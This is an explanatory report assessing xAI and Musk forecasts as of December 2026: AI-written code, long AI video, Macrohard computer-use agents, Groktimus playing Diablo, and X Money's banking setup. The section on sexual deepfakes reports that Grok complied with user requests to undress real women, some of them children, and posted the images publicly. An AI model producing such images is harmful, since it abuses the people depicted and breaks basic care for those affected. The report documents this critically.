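To rule out wrong answers as well, someone has to specify the right ones. That takes one line for `larger`, but a specification for a payroll system would have to cover every tax rule and exception. People would need to read it, argue about it and update it, much as they do with source code now. If AI delivered proven binaries, programmers might stop reading code, but they would still need a precise, readable description of what each program should do.

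### How people were writing software in December 2026

Much of what Musk said about people no longer coding had come true at the leading AI companies. Moadel (2026) reported that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning added to the shared version of a product. The figure appeared in *Elon Musk*, the same 24/7 Wall St. article that had placed Musk's remarks at a conference.

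People were typing much less source code themselves, but the total amount was growing. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and all of it still went through compilers or similar tools. The AI models that ranked above Grok in coding also produced source code.

An agent can take a request in plain English, write the source code, run the compiler, fix the errors and deliver a finished program. A user who never opens the files might reasonably think that AI had created the binary directly. If Musk meant only this, his prediction was close to the truth, but he had said that AI would "bypass even traditional coding" and do better than any compiler.

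His own company also kept writing source code. In May, Musk described a new system for training Grok 5 that could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, the software library xAI had been using, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026). A system for running the models, written in C, would follow. Дорошенко writes in *Прощавай, Python*, a Ukrainian report from late June, that Musk wanted to remove layers of software that were slowing Grok down and planned to rewrite both systems within about three months in C and C++, languages that need a compiler.

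At the February meeting, a speaker from the coding team told engineers who write compilers or kernels (the low-level routines that run on AI chips) to consider "whether it's still worth it". In July xAI published the source code of its coding agent as SpaceXAI's *grok-build*. After its October name change, the company was still recruiting engineers to write kernels, in SpaceXAI's job listing *Software Engineer, Kernels/CUDA (C++)*.

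Musk's August comparison with assembly may turn out to be a better forecast than the one he made in February. Compilers still produce assembly and a few specialists still write it, but most programmers never look at it. In *Prediction*, tjltjl expects source code to survive in the same way, with most people working from a plain explanation of what the program should do. By December 2026, some people were already using coding agents in roughly this way.

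Musk's deadline is 31 December. As of early December, no major AI company was known to offer a system that wrote whole applications as binaries without source code. One could still appear by the deadline, but programmers worldwide would not stop needing source code by then, so that part of the prediction has almost certainly failed.

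## The forecast of 20-minute AI videos by the end of 2026

A member of the Imagine team, listed as "Hatin" in the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, said that by the end of 2026 xAI would likely have models that make videos of 10 or 20 minutes "in one shot without any intervention". Imagine's limit at the time was 10 seconds, so the forecast meant videos at least 60 times as long within eleven months.

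The same speaker said xAI would later render videos in real time, so that people could build a world and interact with it. Musk then predicted that most AI compute would go to understanding and generating video in real time, and said he expected xAI to lead in both. Neither speaker gave a date.

The team had some reason for confidence. Imagine 1.0, which xAI had announced eight days earlier, topped an independent quality ranking and cost far less than its competitors, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Imagine's rise was probably a little less sudden than the speakers made it sound, since xAI had bought Hotshot, an AI video start-up, in March 2025.

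But a high rank for short clips is weak evidence of how good long ones will be. TechSpot reproduced a post by one user who tried the new version and found that "it gets very messy at 10 seconds".

### How a video generator works

Imagine uses diffusion, the standard method for generating images and video. In training, developers add random noise, like the static on an untuned television, to a clip paired with a description, and have the model predict the noise. After many examples, the model can estimate what a badly corrupted clip originally looked like.

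To make a new video, the model starts with pure noise and the user's description. It removes the noise gradually, typically over dozens of steps. Large shapes and movements emerge before details such as hair.

A video model usually works on every frame of a clip at once. If it made each frame separately, the shade of a red coat might change slightly from one frame to the next, 24 times a second. Most current systems prevent this with attention, in which the model compares each part of the clip with every other part before calculating how any of them should look.

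### Why length is hard

At 24 frames a second, a 10-second clip has 240 frames and a 10-minute video has 14,400, or 60 times as many. The number of pairs of frames grows much faster, from about 29,000 to about 104 million, so comparing every frame with every other takes roughly 3,600 times as much computation. A 20-minute video takes about 14,400 times as much as the 10-second clip.

The total computation would be somewhat less than that, because other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to the number of frames. A 10-minute video made this way would therefore need between 60 and 3,600 times as much computation as the clip. The chips would also have to hold far more data in memory at once.

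Developers reduce the work by compressing the video first. If a system shrinks the height and width of each frame by a factor of 8 and combines every four frames into one, a 10-second clip at 1,280 by 720 pixels goes from 221 million pixels to 864,000 compressed cells. The model removes noise from the cells, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

Compression is a large part of why AI video is practical, but it shrinks short and long videos by the same factor, so the longer one still has 60 times as many cells. Reducing its computation to that of the clip by compressing time alone would require each cell to cover 240 frames instead of four. That is ten seconds of film, long enough for a person to cross a room and sit down.

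Another way is to generate the video in chunks. Sixty 10-second chunks take only about 60 times as much computation as one, because the model never compares the first minute with the ninth. But if a character leaves the room in the first minute and comes back in the ninth, the model may have no record of what she was wearing.

Small errors also carry over from one chunk to the next. If each join had a 99% chance of keeping a character's face the same, and the joins were independent, the face would stay the same through all 59 joins of a 10-minute video about 55% of the time. For a 20-minute video, the chance would fall to about 30%.

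Imagine's extension feature is a simple version of this method. It continues a video from its last frame, which doesn't show how fast anything was moving or what was outside the picture. In May 2026 the source clip could be up to 15 seconds long and the extension up to 10, according to xAI's *Video Extension*, so one extension gave 25 seconds at most. A video that long was too long to extend again, so a user who wanted more had to cut a clip from the end, extend it and join the pieces by hand.

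### Whether joined scenes count as "one shot"

Films avoid much of the problem because they consist mostly of short shots. A 10-minute film can have more than a hundred cuts, and after each one the audience expects the camera to have moved. The people, places and story have to stay consistent across the cuts.

An AI agent can take advantage of this by writing a script, making reference pictures of each character, and having the video model use those pictures to generate each shot separately. It then checks the results, redoes the bad shots and edits everything together. No model has to handle more than a few seconds of video at a time, and the agent's notes make up for the video model's missing memory.

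The price would not be a serious obstacle. In November xAI charged developers from $0.08 per second for its main video model, so ten minutes cost $48 at the lowest rate, before any retakes. If the agent discarded three shots out of four, ten minutes would still cost under $200.

People who work with AI use "one-shot" to mean completing a task from a single request, whereas in film it means an unbroken take, which would rule out joined scenes. The speaker almost certainly meant the AI sense, having added that users would only need to supply their imagination and "our model, our agents will do it for you". In that sense, a film edited by an agent would count, provided that no person chose the takes or did the editing.

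### Worlds that respond in real time

Interactive worlds are harder to generate than long videos. At 24 frames a second, the system has about 42 milliseconds per frame on average, and it has to react when the user turns left. A model that generates a whole clip at once can't do that, because it settles the end of the clip together with the beginning. The system has to generate very short chunks in order, which brings back the problem of drift, and people can stay in the world for hours with no fixed end. There is also no time for an agent to reject a bad take.

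xAI's public video service did not work like this in November. A developer sent a request, checked back until the video was ready and then downloaded it, as xAI's *Image & Video Overview* explains.

There is still a good argument for Musk's prediction about compute. A saved video is generated once, however many people watch it, whereas a real-time world needs computing power for every second each person spends in it. At the time of the meeting, Imagine's users were making about 50 million videos a day of up to 10 seconds each, or at most 139,000 hours of footage. If only one million people spent an hour a day in generated worlds, that would take seven times as much footage.

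The argument depends on people wanting such worlds, and on other uses of AI growing more slowly. So far, much of the demand has come from coding agents and other language models, including those of Anthropic, which rents xAI's chips. Musk also included video understanding, which could cover cars and robots that analyse what their cameras see. The prediction has no date, so it can't be proved wrong, but xAI shifted its priorities away from it during 2026.

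### How many images and videos Imagine was producing

The Imagine team's usage figures of nearly 50 million videos a day and 6 billion images in 30 days were internal metrics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*.

The team's figure of nearly 50 million videos a day fits what xAI had published shortly before. Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) quoted a company post of 2 February that reported 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, an average of 41.5 million a day. Usage may have grown by the time of the meeting, or the team may have quoted a busy day. Both numbers come from xAI, so neither independently confirms the other.

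Both figures also count files, not people or anything a viewer watched, and neither shows how many of the results anyone kept. Someone who tries eight versions of a joke and keeps one may have added eight videos to the total. xAI's service for developers can return up to ten images for one request.

The comparison with Google's 1 billion Nano Banana images was wrong. According to Li's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images*, that total covered just under two months, not 30 days, and counted only images from the Pro version of the model. Android Central's *Google's Nano Banana Pro hits key milestone* put the period at 53 days.

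| Count | Period | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine videos | 30 days to 2 February 2026 | 1.245 billion | 41.5 million |
| Imagine images | 30 days to about 10 February 2026 | 6 billion | 200 million |
| Nano Banana Pro images | 53 days from 20 November 2025 | 1 billion | 19 million |

The mistake about the period understated xAI's lead. Imagine was producing more than ten times as many images per day as Nano Banana Pro, not six times.

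The mistake about the product matters more, and it favoured xAI. Google gave free users only three Pro images a day, after which they could make up to 100 with the ordinary Nano Banana. The one billion figure excludes those ordinary images. If people made ten of them for each Pro image, Google's total for 30 days would have been about 6.2 billion, slightly more than Imagine's. The true ratio is unknown, but ten to one is plausible given those limits. The periods covered by the two companies' figures also barely overlap.

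The claim to be ahead of all competitors combined is the hardest to check. Musk made it about images and videos together, "based on the last numbers I saw", while the team member made it about videos only, "to the best of our knowledge". A week earlier, AI researcher Ethan He had posted a similar claim about videos only, naming OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo.

Testing the narrower claim, about videos alone, would require every rival's total for the same 30 days, including the Chinese companies', with the same rule for what counts as a video. The claim is plausible because Imagine was inside X, where anyone could long-press a picture and turn it into a video. Musk's version, which also counts images, is much weaker. It depends mainly on images, which outnumbered Imagine's videos by about four to one, and even the comparison with Google alone doesn't hold up for images.

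KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site that reproduced He's post, added an editor's note attributing the volume mainly to sexual content and free access.

### The sexual deepfakes

From late December 2025, X users replied to photographs of real women and asked Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often did, and posted the result publicly under the original picture, where the woman and her followers could see it. Some of the pictures were of children.

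The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,000 appeared to show children. Fortune (2026) reports that this estimate covers 29 December to 8 January. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, a figure The Verge called conservative.

The estimates are closer than they look because the first covers a longer period, eleven days. They average about 270,000 and 200,000 images a day, and the higher one isn't limited to women. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, so it is not a neutral party. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in early 2026. But the newspaper's similar figure makes it hard to dismiss the Center's estimate as a product of that dispute.

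Other tools could already make such pictures. According to a press article in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), experts on online harassment thought X was different because the images were public and so numerous. The article compared X with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok was posting several times that many images every day, though the numbers are not directly comparable because videos take more work than images.

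One of the women was Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who sued. St. Clair, who is Jewish, alleges that Grok produced an image of her in a bikini covered with swastikas, and that the more she complained, the more users targeted her. According to Fortune, Musk's company countersued almost immediately, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue in Texas.

In January, X restricted image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The Verge reported that use of Grok to undress people in images declined after X imposed limits. But image generation stayed free in Grok's own app and on its website, where the results were not public and outside researchers could not count them.

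Governments also acted that month. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British media regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images.

At the meeting a few weeks later, the Imagine team presented its growth without mentioning any of this. TechCrunch, in an article that BusinessGhana copied, pointed out that the usage figures were hard to separate from the flood of deepfakes. The total of 6 billion images covers 30 days beginning around 11 January, after both the Center's count and the new restriction, so it probably excludes most of the images that caused the scandal. The video count began around 3 January and overlaps with the worst of the scandal.

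Even at the higher estimate, the sexualised images that Grok posted on X would have been about 0.14% of Imagine's later daily output. The researchers counted only what Grok posted publicly, so this figure doesn't show how common sexual content was in Imagine overall. xAI has the data to work that out, but gave the meeting only the totals.

### The longest videos by early December 2026

Imagine's limit for a single generation rose from 10 seconds in February to 15 by May, according to xAI's *Video Overview*, and was still 15 when the company updated its documentation on 13 November. A 10-minute video would be 40 times as long.

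xAI had improved other things in the meantime. The maximum resolution went from 720p to 1080p, and the newer model could match speech to lip movements. Developers could also give it up to 14 reference images and fix the first and last frames of a clip. The last two features are what someone would want for joining clips into a longer film, so the team may have been working towards the forecast by that route.

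The best-known attempt came out on 23 October, when xAI released a seven-minute version of the *Odyssey* as the first episode of a series. The credits listed Wonder Studios and a director, Dev Walker, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, reported that Walker and the studio had edited the episode together from Imagine footage. At 15 seconds per clip, the episode would have required at least 28 clips.

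The *Odyssey* was shorter than the 20 minutes forecast and involved human intervention, which the forecast had excluded. It also fell well short of the full-length film by the end of the year that Musk promised in July, after the meeting.

Higgsfield, a competitor that sells AI video tools, got further in October, when it raised its video length limit from about one minute to more than ten, according to gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026). According to the article, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps characters and lighting consistent over that length. Astra is a general-purpose model, so it may be planning scenes that a separate video model then draws, though gen-ai.news calls the result longer "native" generation. Either method would fit the Imagine team member's wording if one request produces the whole video.

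The forecast was therefore roughly right about what AI video tools could do by the end of 2026, but it referred to xAI's own models. In November, as The Information reported, xAI laid off most of the people who might have fulfilled it. The company could still reach the 10-minute mark by 31 December with an agent that turned one request into forty clips and joined them, but its November developer documentation lists no such product.

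## Macrohard, the plan to do the work of whole companies in software

Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025 as an attempt to simulate software companies such as Microsoft with AI. At the February meeting, its new leader, Toby Pohlen, mostly described a single simulated worker, an AI that operates a computer. Musk was more interested in combining such workers into a whole company. Bloomberg Law described Macrohard that week as "an AI software company run by digital agents".

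In the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, Pohlen calls the worker a real-time "human emulator" that can do "anything on a computer that a human is able to do". He says this includes using advanced engineering and medical software, and that there should be rocket engines designed entirely by AI.

A widely repeated version of this quotation has "a computer" instead of "a human". The transcript is unreliable in places, but "human" is almost certainly right. Pohlen had just said "human emulator", and he then called computer use one of the last areas where AI was significantly worse than people. With "a computer", the quotation would also promise nothing new.

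A colleague listed as John explained why the AI should work through the screen. xAI's reasoning models could already use a command line, but he estimated that 80% to 95% of the world's software has a graphical interface, with windows, buttons and menus. An AI that sees the screen and moves the mouse could use these programs as people do, even those without an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that lets one program control another. John's estimate somewhat exaggerates the need for this, because plenty of these programs also have an API.

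### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent has to enter an invoice in an old accounting program. It takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instructions. The model finds the "New invoice" button and outputs an action, such as a click 412 pixels from the left and 96 from the top. Ordinary software makes the click and takes another screenshot. The model checks that a blank form has opened and chooses the next action, and this repeats until the invoice is entered.

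If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent of each other. The same calculation gives these success rates for other cases:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
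| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, the agent has to make mistakes a tenth as often.

The check after each click lets an agent recover from many mistakes. If the agent notices and undoes nine mistakes out of ten, its effective reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. But some actions, such as paying the invoice or emailing a customer, are hard to undo.

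Real mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads one program's date format may get every invoice in that program wrong and do well everywhere else. So an agent can have a good average and still almost never complete certain jobs.

### From one worker to a whole company

Musk argued at the meeting that the most valuable companies have digital output and "don't actually make hardware", so it should be possible to emulate any of them completely. He therefore thought Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project, and he predicted an age of prosperity that people could barely imagine.

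His premise is only partly true. Nvidia and Apple, two of the most valuable companies in the world, sell physical products. They pay other companies to do most of the manufacturing, so their own output is arguably digital, in the form of designs and software. Amazon's output is much harder to describe as digital because the company runs warehouses and delivery vans.

The larger gap in the argument is that a company with digital output may still need inputs that are not digital. The finished design of Pohlen's rocket engine, for example, is a set of files, but engineers get it right by firing real engines on test stands and finding out what breaks. An AI could plan the tests and read the results, but someone would still have to build and fire the engine. Software companies depend less on the physical world, but they still need data centres, and their salespeople often win large customers in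 person.

A company also has to keep information for years. A support worker may need to know in November what a colleague promised a customer in March, and why. An agent that works only from the current screen can't learn this unless someone wrote it down and the agent can find the record.

Coordination gets harder as the number of workers grows. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, so they can't all keep each other informed, and a simulated company would need something like departments and managers. If all the agents ran on the same model, they would also tend to overlook the same things, so an agent reviewing another's work could easily miss a fault that the first agent had missed. Two people who trained in different places are less likely to miss the same fault.

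The need for someone to be responsible also limits how much of a company can run without people, even if its AI makes few mistakes. An AI can draft a contract or fill in a tax return, but it can't sit on a board or go to prison for fraud. Customers, courts and banks will want a person to answer for the company's decisions, and that person will want to check at least the important ones.

None of these obstacles looks permanent, except perhaps the last, and an AI company would not have to copy a human one in every detail. Twenty people supervising thousands of agents might do the work of a company of 5,000, which would be an enormous change even without complete emulation.

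But emulating a company's work would not reproduce its value. Much of Microsoft's value lies in customers who already use its products and would find switching troublesome. If xAI could cheaply reproduce Microsoft's software, rivals with similar AI could too, so prices would fall. Customers would get most of the benefit, which fits Musk's prediction of general prosperity better than it fits a plan for xAI to become as valuable as the companies it emulates.

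SpaceX bought Cursor, a company whose output is digital, for $60 billion. That price would have been hard to justify if Macrohard had been close to emulating such companies, unless SpaceX mainly wanted things that no AI could copy, such as Cursor's customers and data.

### Pohlen's exit and the move to Tesla

Pohlen left xAI 16 days after Musk announced that he would lead Macrohard. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the project was reportedly on "pause" by mid-March. Business Insider reported that xAI had frozen hiring for Macrohard and suspended a data project that employed 600 contractors. More than 20 Macrohard engineers had left the company or moved to other teams.

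On 11 March, the same week, Musk announced that Macrohard was a joint project with Tesla, his car company, and was also called Digital Optimus. Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot. Knobloch's *„Macrohard“* described the plan as a merger of xAI's project with a separate Tesla agent. The two reports are compatible, since xAI could pause its own version while Tesla's continued. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, moved over to reboot Macrohard, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*.

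The new design divided the work between two models. A small, fast Tesla model would process the last five seconds of screen video, along with recent mouse and keyboard actions, and choose the next action. Grok would set the overall direction. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Unveils Digital Optimus* (2026) reported that Musk compared Grok to a much more advanced version of turn-by-turn navigation. The Tesla model would then be like the driver, who reacts to traffic without having to know the whole route. Because the Tesla model would use only five seconds of video, any longer memory would have to come from Grok.

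Musk also said the fast model would run on Tesla's AI4 chip, which he priced at $650, and would use xAI's more expensive Nvidia hardware sparingly. Tesla already puts AI4 in its cars. The next day he said that a parked Tesla with the chip could "do office work for you when not driving", according to Jain (2026), in *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*. Using chips that drivers have already paid for would be cheap, though a company might hesitate to run its payroll on computers in other people's cars.

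Some Tesla shareholders had reason to object to the partnership. A pension fund had sued in June 2024, alleging that Musk diverted Tesla's AI staff and Nvidia chips to xAI for his own benefit. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) argued that the announcement destroyed Musk's defence that the two companies did different things. In September 2024 he had written that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI", but Grok was now directing a Tesla product. The partnership was part of an agreement under which Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI.

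The contradiction is a little weaker than Electrek suggested. Musk's 2024 explanation was that xAI's models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars, and under the March design Grok would run in xAI's data centres instead. But the project still makes it harder to argue that xAI and Tesla had little use for each other's technology.

### Grok Bot and the September demonstration

On 11 August, six months after the meeting, xAI released a product close to Pohlen's description. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it as a team of agents with their own computer in the cloud. The agents sign in to the customer's usual programs, including ones without a clean API, and ask the customer when something needs approval. xAI says its own teams used an early version for sales, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes.

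The approval step handles responsibility in the simplest way, by leaving it with the customer. It also helps with errors, provided the agent can identify which actions are risky enough to need approval. Grok Bot is less ambitious than an emulated company, because a person still decides what work to hand over.

Its connection to Macrohard is unclear. Customers downloaded the Mac version from Cursor's servers, and Cursor subscribers had access from the first day, so Cursor may have contributed more to it than Pohlen's old team did. It is also weak evidence of what Grok could do alone, because the plan was for it to use Anthropic's Claude.

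In September xAI planned a three-day livestream about using Grok Bot to turn ideas into working businesses, according to *SpaceX AI team to livestream how it uses Grok to build businesses* (Sunil, 2026). The programme covered engineering and product management on the first day, sales and customer support on the second, and marketing on the third. These are most of a software company's departments, but xAI was offering to help the people who work in them do their jobs, which is easier than replacing the whole company and probably easier to sell.

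### Groktimus plays Diablo

The Tesla side of the project reappeared on 1 December, US time, when xAI's X account began streaming a game of *Diablo IV* played by Groktimus, an AI that xAI and Tesla had developed together. In *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*, the Chinese journalist henry (2026) traces Groktimus back to Digital Optimus and describes the same two-part design that Musk had outlined in March.

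Groktimus controlled a level-41 character on the game's Hard setting, on a team with three human players. It fought monsters, finished a quest and returned to town for the reward. Elluswamy said Groktimus used the same technology as Tesla's self-driving software and Optimus, taking in streaming video and producing mouse and keyboard actions. It had no access to the game's memory or internal commands, according to henry.

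This is a real advance in speed over most computer-use agents, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents, henry says, mostly take a screenshot, think and then act. If such an agent needs three seconds per action, it makes only 20 moves a minute, which is too slow to keep its character alive when monsters attack. Musk had said in March that "no other company can yet do this", and for fast games he may have been right.

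Speed matters much less for office work. At three seconds per action, the slower agent finishes a 100-step invoice job in five minutes, which is fast enough for most accounts departments. Accuracy matters more, and an action game is a poor test of it because a player who misses a monster can strike again a moment later, and three human teammates can cover for worse mistakes. Faster control would be more useful for video calls or for engineering programs where people drag and rotate parts.

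Some viewers doubted that Groktimus was playing unaided. The stream displayed the keys and mouse movements that reached the game, but a script or a person could have sent the same signals. Korean viewers thought a human had briefly taken over at one point. The Korean report *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) notes that foreign media also saw a need to verify the technology and connected the demonstration with talk of a merger between Tesla and SpaceX. Nobody has shown that the stream was faked. A test on a game the system had never practised, with outsiders controlling the computer, would settle most doubts.

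The stream also included no score that could be compared with those of other agents. The closest current comparison is Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58% and Grok 4.7 scored 38%. It measures planning and persistence, which are Grok's part of the design, but not the use of a screen. If every task took 100 steps and any mistake caused failure, a difference of about half a percentage point in reliability per step, roughly 99.5% for Fable and 99.0% for Grok, would be enough to produce that 20-point gap.

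In October, Musk's companies said Groktimus could get through half of *Diablo*'s campaign, and in November they said it had reached a much harder setting on the AI4 chip. It was still an early test version in December. According to henry, Musk next plans to put the same abilities into the physical Optimus robot, which he expects to sit at a computer and play games in 2027. A robot at a keyboard would use the same software more slowly, but it could also do some of the physical work that an emulated company would need.

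## X Money and the standalone chat app

Musk gave X Money, the payments service inside X, an earlier date than any other product he discussed at the meeting. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he expected it to move from a closed beta among staff to a limited external beta "in the next month or two", or by about 10 April 2026. He expected it to then "go worldwide to all X users", but gave no date for that.

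Musk said X Money should become "the place where all the money is", and that people should be able to live their lives on the X app if they wanted to. Nearly ten months later, X Money was a debit account with a high interest rate, open only to people in the United States.

### Three years of launch dates

X Money was already late when Musk spoke. In 2023 he had said that X could become "the biggest financial institution in the world" and that people would not need a bank account. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted both remarks in an April 2026 letter to him (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In January 2024 the company wrote in a blog post that it would soon launch payments between users (Yale Journal on Regulation). Its target was the end of that year (Shopifreaks, *X opens X Money to all U.S. Premium subscribers*, 2026).

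X missed that date. Bloomberg Government's *X Taps Visa as First Digital-Wallet Partner for ‘Everything App’* (2025) reported that X announced Visa as its first partner in January 2025. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, called the deal the "first of many big announcements about X Money this year", according to Fortune. But X Money had not launched publicly by the end of the year.

Access widened in stages during 2026:

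| Date | Who could use X Money |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Staff only |
| 3 March | William Shatner, then people with invitations |
| 25 June | Some Premium+ subscribers in the US |
| 27 July | Premium and Premium+ subscribers in the US, gradually |
| 31 August | All Premium and Premium+ subscribers in the US |
| 23 September | US users without a subscription |

William Shatner, the *Star Trek* actor, seems to have been the first outsider with access to X Money. Finviz reported that he posted screenshots of the service on 3 March, three weeks after the meeting. He then auctioned 42 invitations for his charity at $1,000 each, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Recruits William Shatner To Promote A Controversial New X Feature*. In *Elon Musk Teases 'X Money' Payments Platform*, Inabinet (2026) wrote on 4 March that only employees had previously had access and that X planned to send another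 156 invitations.

Musk therefore kept his first promise about a week before the earlier of his two dates. The test had only around 200 people, but he had called it "limited", and the testers did not work for him. If a celebrity charity auction does not count, the external beta began on 25 June, 76 days late.

In March, Musk gave a new date for X Money, saying that early public access would begin in April, according to Business Today. X did not let in ordinary subscribers until 25 June, and then only some of those who paid for Premium+, its most expensive tier (Roboin's *X rolls out X Money to paid users in the U.S* (2026)).

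X Money launched in the United States on 27 July, 167 days after the meeting. Hall (2026) wrote in *X Money officially launches in the US with Apple Wallet support* that the service had left its invite-only beta. The next day, the Associated Press still described it as invite-only in ABC News' *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026), and Doctor of Credit (2026), a personal finance site, noted that access seemed very limited. X probably announced the launch to all subscribers at once and then admitted them gradually. Crowdfund Insider's *In-App Payments* reported that X later opened the service to every Premium and Premium+ subscriber with an American account.

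### Where a customer's money goes

Suppose a customer moves $500 into X Money. Visa Direct, Visa's system for sending money to and from debit cards, takes the money from her card almost at once. It becomes a deposit at Cross River Bank in New Jersey, and she sees the balance in the X app.

If she sends $100 to a friend who also has X Money, the records change to show that the $100 belongs to the friend. Very little money has to move between banks, which partly explains why X can make these payments instant and free. If the friend wants to move the money to another debit card immediately, X charges 1.75%, or $1.75. Customers also get a Visa debit card, so they can spend their balance in shops that have no connection to X.

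X relies on Cross River's banking licence because it is not a bank itself. This is common among finance apps because getting a licence is slow. The Next Web's *X Money can cut off your account over what you post* points out that regulators rejected an application for a US trust charter from Wise, a money transfer company.

Cross River (2026) announced X Money as the first service for payments between users "Built Into a U.S. Social Media Platform". That claim is wrong, or at least depends on a narrow definition, because Snapchat and Facebook's Messenger let Americans send each other money about a decade earlier.

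### What the deposit insurance covers

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, repays each customer up to $250,000 if a bank fails. This insurance applies if Cross River fails, but not if X Money does. Because customers deposit money through X rather than directly with the bank, coverage also depends on accurate records of how much belongs to each customer.

The Next Web cites the example of Synapse, which connected finance apps to banks and collapsed in April 2024. More than 100,000 people lost access to over $265 million, and roughly $95 million went missing. Customers had read that the FDIC insured their money, but no bank had failed, so the insurance did not help them. X Money's accounts are at Cross River itself, a simpler arrangement that lowers this risk but does not remove it.

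X also advertises up to $10 million of insurance through a sweep programme, which spreads a large balance among other banks so that each holds no more than the usual limit of $250,000. X enrols customers automatically but lets them opt out, according to PYMNTS's *X Opens X Money to Premium Subscribers Ahead of Broader Launch*.

X says in its FAQ that the programme does not guarantee that limit. The FDIC also counts any other money the customer has at the same bank toward it. For example, if someone already has $200,000 at KeyBank, one of the 46 banks on X's list, and the programme sends another $100,000 there, $50,000 is uninsured. Few customers have enough money for this to matter, but for those who do, the list is worth checking.

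### How X can pay 6%

At launch, Premium+ subscribers earned 6% a year. Premium subscribers earned 4%, or 6% if they had received at least $1,000 in direct deposits within the previous 34 days. 9to5Mac's *X Money FAQ* says that wages and X's payments to people who post on the site both count. An ordinary transfer from savings would not, so the condition was harder to meet than the Associated Press implied when it wrote that customers had to deposit $1,000.

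Premium cost $84 a year and Premium+ cost $395. The Associated Press and The Next Web both calculated that a customer would need about $1,600 in the account for the interest to cover Premium at its monthly price, and $6,600 for Premium+. Those figures don't account for the interest the money could earn elsewhere. According to 9to5Mac, the best online savings accounts paid around 4%, so X Money's advantage was only 2 percentage points. At that difference, someone who subscribed just for the interest would need $4,200 to break even with Premium, or nearly $20,000 with Premium+.

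In her letter, Warren asked how X could afford the rate when the Federal Reserve's target for short-term interest rates was 3.5% to 3.75%. She asked whether the answer was "risky investments, intrusive data monetization activities, or gimmicks". The Next Web raised the same question after the launch.

If a bank can safely earn about 3.6% on a deposit, a 6% yield costs someone roughly 2.4 percentage points, or $240 a year on $10,000. A Premium+ subscription would more than cover that, but on $100,000 the cost would be $2,400 a year, about six times the subscription price.

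X is most likely subsidising the account to attract customers, as many new finance apps do. Risky investment is less likely because Cross River and the other banks hold the deposits, so X cannot invest them as it likes. A subsidy is also easy to withdraw, and X's terms allow it to change the rates at any time.

The debit card pays 3% cash back, which looks even harder to sustain, because shops usually pay far less than 3% in fees on debit card purchases. View from the Wing, a travel blog, called both offers "super rich" and argued in its headline that they could not last. By 22 September, X had stopped paying cash back on utility bills, insurance, university fees and purchases at wholesale clubs, according to Doctor of Credit. People could easily have moved these large, regular payments to the card, so X was probably limiting its losses.

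The next day X dropped the requirement to subscribe, the cost of which had made the account a poor deal for people with small balances. But the site still listed 4% as the rate for the basic tier.

### Why the launch stopped at the US border

In the United States, a company that takes money from one person to pay another generally needs a money-transmitter licence from each state where it has customers. Each state sets its own rules, but applicants typically have to show that they have enough capital, put up a financial guarantee, submit their managers to background checks and accept regular inspections.

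X had 40 of these licences by January 2025, according to a press report that Warren cited. In July 2026, The Next Web counted 41 states and Washington, D.C. X gained very few in those eighteen months, which suggests that the remaining states are the hardest to get licences in.

New York and Massachusetts had not granted X a licence at launch. That does not necessarily mean they had refused one, although The Next Web used the heading "Two states said no". Morgan (2026), in *Elon Musk Launches X Money for US Premium, Premium+ with 6% Yield*, mentions limits in both states. According to Doctor of Credit, New Yorkers can open an account but do not get the 6% yield because X lacks a licence there. Instead, they can get a $300 bonus after receiving $3,000 in direct deposits. That equals a year's interest at 6% on $5,000, so it may be the better offer for people with modest savings.

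The count of 41 leaves seven other states without a licence. This may be why Bakshi's *'X Money' launched for Premium X users across most US states* described the launch as covering most of the country.

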